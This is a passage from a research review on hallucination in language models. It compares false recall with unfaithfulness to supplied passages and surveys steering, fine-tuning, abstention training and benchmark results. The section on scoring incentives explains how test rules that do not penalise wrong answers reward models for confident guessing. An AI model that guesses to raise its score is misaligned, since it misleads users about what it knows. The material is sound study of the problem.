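Steering against one failure can change the other even if the two don't share a mechanism, because most steering is imprecise. A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later component, including those unrelated to the target behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer2Edit* that this is why strong steering often harms other abilities. They instead use the steering vector to identify relevant attention heads and MLP neurons, then make small changes to the weights of those components. At the same level of general performance, this method improved truthfulness by 9.8% more than the best steering method they tested.

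If reducing one failure makes the other worse, that is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the cause may be damage that a more precise edit would avoid. AARF could cause such damage when it turns down MLP sublayers. If the other failure also became less common, that would be stronger evidence, provided the method was never trained on it, because accidental damage seldom makes a model more accurate.

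A good test would be to learn one edit from closed-book errors alone and another from unfaithful answers alone, then apply each to the other failure. The passages should be accurate, so that "Ukraine" is both the true and the faithful answer. The test would also need random edits of the same size as controls, and a separate count of abstentions. If each edit then corrected the other failure, that would be much stronger evidence for a common cause than SPACE provides.

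Until then, a developer has good reason to use each repair only for the tasks it suits. CAD or steering towards the text suits a question about a contract the user supplied, and should be off when there is no passage. A search system needs to check that the retrieved page is relevant before steering, because the steering will otherwise make the model follow a page that doesn't answer the question. Truthfulness edits suit closed-book questions, but if they stay on while the model reads a document, the model may correct the document from memory.

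## Can one course of training reduce both failures?

Detection and steering deal with errors that a model's weights already produce. Training changes the weights, so it could remove the source of the errors. Post-training follows pretraining and trains the model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers its developers want.

One course of training can probably reduce both failures if it includes questions with and without passages. There is little evidence that training against one failure alone reduces the other. A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions is the easiest part to share between the two kinds of question. Developers still need separate examples for each kind, because which answer to reward depends on whether there is a passage.

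### Do the two error rates fall together?

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models from four companies on both kinds of task. The closed-book part has 2,104 short questions that have answers in Wikipedia but that five open-weight models had all failed to answer correctly. In the grounding part, a model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and instructions to use nothing else. Other models then judge whether its long answer keeps to the document.

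The table shows scores, in percent, for eight of the models, all since superseded. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of right answers and refusals.

| Model | Grounding score | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 |
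| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.6 | 64.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 |

Across all 15 models, the grounding score correlates with closed-book accuracy at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Accuracy is a poor measure of false recall, though, because it counts a refusal as a failure. The share of wrong closed-book answers correlates a little more strongly with the share of failed grounding responses, at 0.45, but this drops to 0.07 without o4 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which did badly on both tests.

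Some pairs of models differ greatly on one test and hardly at all on the other. GPT-5 scored 33 points higher than o3 on grounding, but its closed-book accuracy was about the same. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was slightly less faithful to documents. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that in March 2026 GPT-5.2 led on grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on closed-book questions, with 78.9%.

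A strong correlation would not have shown a shared mechanism, because a larger model with better training data could improve at two unrelated skills. A weak correlation doesn't rule one out, because the tests differ in answer length and scoring as well as in whether they provide a document, and developers may have put more work into one skill than the other. But the scores show that a model can be good at one skill and poor at the other, so a developer can't use a closed-book test to check faithfulness.

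Recall has improved quickly since then. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 expert-level closed-book questions and told them abstaining was better than answering wrongly. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy.

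Much of the difference between the current leaders comes from how often they abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 recalls more of the answers, getting 68% right, but it gets about 22% wrong, over four times Gemini's rate.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can increase false recall if the examples contain facts new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in 2024 by varying the share of new facts in the examples used to fine-tune Google's PaLM 2-M.

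Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, repeated the experiment on three open models and looked for its effects on their activations. They tested which facts each pretrained model already knew, then built seven training sets of equal size, with between 0% and 100% new facts, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Copies trained on more new facts did worse on other closed-book questions, and longer training made the effect stronger.

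They also searched for SAE features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of new facts increased, and steered the worst-affected copies with one feature at a time. The table shows closed-book accuracy in percent, and the last column shows accuracy when steering with the best single feature.

| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on new facts | New facts, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
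| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

Steering a single feature restored between a fifth and two-fifths of the lost accuracy. For the features that Dimakopoulos and colleagues examined most closely, 72–87% of the recovered answers were ones that the copy trained on known facts could also give. Since steering adds no facts, they conclude that some of the knowledge was still in the weights but had become harder to reach.

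That seems right, but the features may be narrower than "access to stored knowledge" suggests. In all three models, steering helped most on questions about countries, capitals and countries of origin, and two of Llama's best features respond to place names. The best steering strengths also pushed the features well past their levels in the copy trained on known facts, so steering did not simply undo the damage.

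All of these tests were closed-book. Weaker access to memory shouldn't stop a model from copying "Brazil" from the altered passage, and might make copying easier, since the model would be less likely to recall "Ukraine". If so, this training would increase false recall while reducing one kind of unfaithfulness.

A closer parallel is what the training examples teach a model to do when it lacks information. In 2024, Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that their training examples paired with unfamiliar material. Depending on those examples, a model learns either to answer confidently or to say "I don't know".

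Training examples with documents can have the same fault. Most of the journalists' summaries that Maynez and colleagues checked included unsupported additions. Training on such summaries gives a model practice in adding material that isn't in the text. Both failures then have the same kind of cause, a target answer that the available information doesn't support. But developers have to filter the two kinds of examples differently, checking closed-book answers against what the model has already learned and document-based answers against the document.

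### Training on passages the model does not need

Even accurate examples can make a model less faithful. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Sachin Goyal and colleagues tested several models throughout instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to carry out requests. The tests used passages that contradicted the models' memory. The models relied on the passages more at first, then gradually less, even though their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

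They attribute this to the mix of training examples. Some can be answered only from the passage, so the model has to learn to use the passage. Others can also be answered from memory, such as when a passage says that Paris is the capital of France, which the model has already learned. Early in training, the examples that require the passage have larger errors, so they cause most of the changes to the weights. Once the model handles those well, the other examples account for more of the remaining error, which the model can reduce by relying more on memory.

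This cause has no counterpart in closed-book recall, because there is no passage to ignore. Relying more on memory might even help closed-book recall slightly. The cause also means that adding more accurate passages won't necessarily make a model more faithful. The examples need answers that the model can't recall, drawn from altered or invented texts or from private documents. Goyal and colleagues tried remedies based on their explanation, with limited gains.

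The inversion may not be inevitable. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models relied less on memory after post-training, though post-training includes more than instruction tuning.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives a more general explanation for false recall, starting with pretraining. Facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one from others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they argue, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But if the model is given a passage that states the date, it can read the date instead of recalling it.

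The second part of the argument concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, then

expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, this threshold is zero, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

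| Cost of a wrong answer | 10% confident | 40% confident | 80% confident | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 | 75% |

The scoring rule can change which model looks better. Among Cheng and colleagues' 15 models, GPT-5 mini came 14th on closed-book accuracy because it declined two-thirds of the questions. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones moves it up to 7th. The same rule puts GPT-5 ahead of o3, by about 25 to 16, although o3 was slightly more accurate. Penalizing wrong answers also has a weakness, because a model that declines every question scores 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested when their benchmark launched.

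These calculations show that guessing raises scores on many tests, but they don't measure how much false recall developers cause by optimizing for those tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models, provides the best evidence on that. Training models to reason through problems reduced their abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. This training typically rewards correct final answers, so the result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument. But it also makes models write at length before answering, which could itself lower abstention.

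### Does the incentive apply when a passage lacks the answer?

When a model is given a passage, the incentive depends on how the test scores responses if the passage lacks the answer. For example, the question about Belarus and Romania might come with only the lines about the Ramayana, which don't answer it.

If every passage in a test contains the answer, a model gains nothing by learning to say that the answer is missing. The grounding part of the FACTS suite has this problem because it includes only requests that a model can fulfill using the document. The incentive to guess is then as strong as on closed-book questions.

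If a test includes unanswerable questions and counts "the text does not say" as correct, scoring by accuracy alone discourages guessing. Let q be the chance that the passage contains the answer and a the chance that the model reads it correctly if so. The expected score is q × a for answering and 1 − q for abstaining. If q = 0.4 and a = 0.9, these scores are 0.36 and 0.60. On a closed-book question with a known answer, abstaining gets no credit.

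The incentive is worst if the test marks answers by whether they are true. "Ukraine" then earns a full point even though the passage is about an Indian epic. A penalty for false answers doesn't help, because a model that is 95% confident in its memory still has an expected score of 0.90 under the AA-Omniscience rule. This training would reduce false recall but also teach the model to go beyond its text. Penalizing wrong answers therefore reduces both failures only if the marking also takes into account which source the model should have used.

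### Training a model to follow the passage

Bi, Huang and colleagues trained models directly on knowledge conflicts in *Context-DPO*, a method from 2024. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. With the altered passage, for example, the preferred answer is "Brazil" and the rejected one is "Ukraine". Training increases the quantity

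log (new ÷ old probability of "Brazil") − log (new ÷ old probability of "Ukraine")

If the probability of "Brazil" rises from 27% to 60% and that of "Ukraine" falls from 73% to 40%, this quantity goes from 0 to 1.4. The model learns to prefer the passage's answer over its own, without learning any geography.

The method improved faithfulness in popular open models by 35% to 280% over their starting levels. Bi and colleagues also report that the models kept their general ability to generate text, but this doesn't show whether false recall rose or fell. Every training pair comes with a passage, and the preferred answer is often factually false, so there is no clear reason why closed-book answers should improve.

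Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn the most reward, can achieve something similar without labelled pairs. Si and colleagues used it in a 2025 method called CANOE. They generated short questions about supplied texts, with answers that a simple rule can check, and report better faithfulness on 11 tasks, including some with long answers. These tasks again test faithfulness, so they don't show whether the method reduces false recall.

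Long answers are harder to reward, because no rule can check every claim in a summary. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize articles, has used a detector that scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Its staff later found such detectors too limited. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* therefore introduces FaithJudge, in which a language model judges each response with the help of hallucinations that people have marked in other responses. A judge like this could supply the reward for training on documents, but not for training on closed-book questions, where it has no document to compare the answer with.

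### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues in 2025, comes closest to a single method for both settings. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely and those that score below it less likely.

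The table shows this calculation for three invented questions with eight answers each. The last three columns give the difference from the average, without a rescaling step.

| Eight answers | Average reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 7 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.875 | none | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.375 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
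| 6 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −1.625 |

Training thus favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it otherwise. A right answer always gets a higher reward than an abstention. With only two levels of reward, an abstention would count as a wrong answer. All eight answers to the first question would then get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

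*TruthRL* reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on four sets of questions. The gains held whether or not the model had retrieved documents, so this is the best evidence that one scoring rule can help in both settings.

The study by Wei and colleagues is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because it rewards an answer for matching the reference answer, whether the model took it from the documents or from memory. A model that ignored irrelevant documents and answered correctly from memory would earn the full reward, although a user who wanted answers only from the text would call that unfaithful. Gains in both settings also don't show that training in one helps in the other.

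### Does learned abstention carry over?

*AbstentionBench* covers 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, which have passages, and KUQ, which doesn't. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were little better at abstaining, and that a carefully written instruction to abstain helped but did not solve the problem. Abstention also dropped after reasoning training, which suggests that post-training can weaken it across many kinds of question at once. It is less clear whether post-training can strengthen abstention as broadly.

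*RefusalBench* (Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tests only how models handle provided passages. The researchers altered texts in 176 ways to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and tested more than 30 models. When given several documents, even leading models refused correctly less than half the time. Noticing a problem in a text and identifying it were separate skills, and neither model size nor longer reasoning improved the results. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that training can improve refusal. However, learning to spot a contradiction between two documents may not teach a model anything about the gaps in its memory.

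The FACTS scores offer an indirect clue. Models that often declined the suite's closed-book questions also tended to decline the questions for which they could use a search engine.

| Model | Declined, closed-book | Declined, with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.9% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 21.5% |
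| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4% | 4.4% |

Across all 15 models, the correlation is 0.67 (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.9), a clearer link than the one between the two error rates. A general readiness to abstain therefore seems to carry over between the two settings, which fits the idea of a shared last step. But Cheng and colleagues tested several models from each company, and a company may train its models to be cautious in both settings. In the smaller open models in the Commit-Abstain Circuit study, the tendency to answer unanswerable questions was much less consistent between questions with and without passages.

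Whether a model abstains on the right questions also matters more than how often it abstains. Even in closed-book recall, learned refusal can cover some errors and miss others. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse when it was guessing, but it still answered most questions on which a strong association misled it. Transferring refusal from recall to questions about a provided passage is probably harder.

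A direct test would need four copies of one model. One would get no abstention training, one would train on closed-book questions, one on passages, and one on a mixture of the same total size. If the closed-book copy declined to answer when the Ramayana passage named no country, but answered when the passage did name one, the skill would have carried over. If it declined in both cases, it would only have become more cautious.

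### What a joint course would need

A developer can use the same reinforcement learning procedure and the same penalty for errors in every setting, but each setting needs its own answer key. The table gives one possible set of rewards for a model that should rely on the passage whenever there is one.

| Setting | "Ukraine" | "Brazil" | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Passage agrees with memory | +1 | −1 | 0 |
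| Passage says Brazil | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Passage lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training on only the first two rows could reduce false recall, but it would not teach the model to give the text priority. Training on only the third row would teach it to follow the text, but would not make it better at recognising what it doesn't know. The fourth row differs from the first because saying that the text lacks the answer is correct, whereas "I don't know" on a closed-book question is only better than a wrong answer.

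The prompts must also make clear which source has priority, because the rewards in the third row should be reversed when the user wants the truth about the world. Without that instruction, the model would get conflicting rewards for the same answer to the same prompt.

Closed-book examples have to be chosen for each model, since a fact that one model knows may be new to another. Examples with passages are easier to reuse, because whether a text supports an answer doesn't depend on the model. Even so, such an example trains a model to use the passage only if the model can't already answer from memory.

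After training, developers should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately in each of the four settings. A single accuracy figure would not show the improvement if a model had learned to abstain on questions it used to get wrong.
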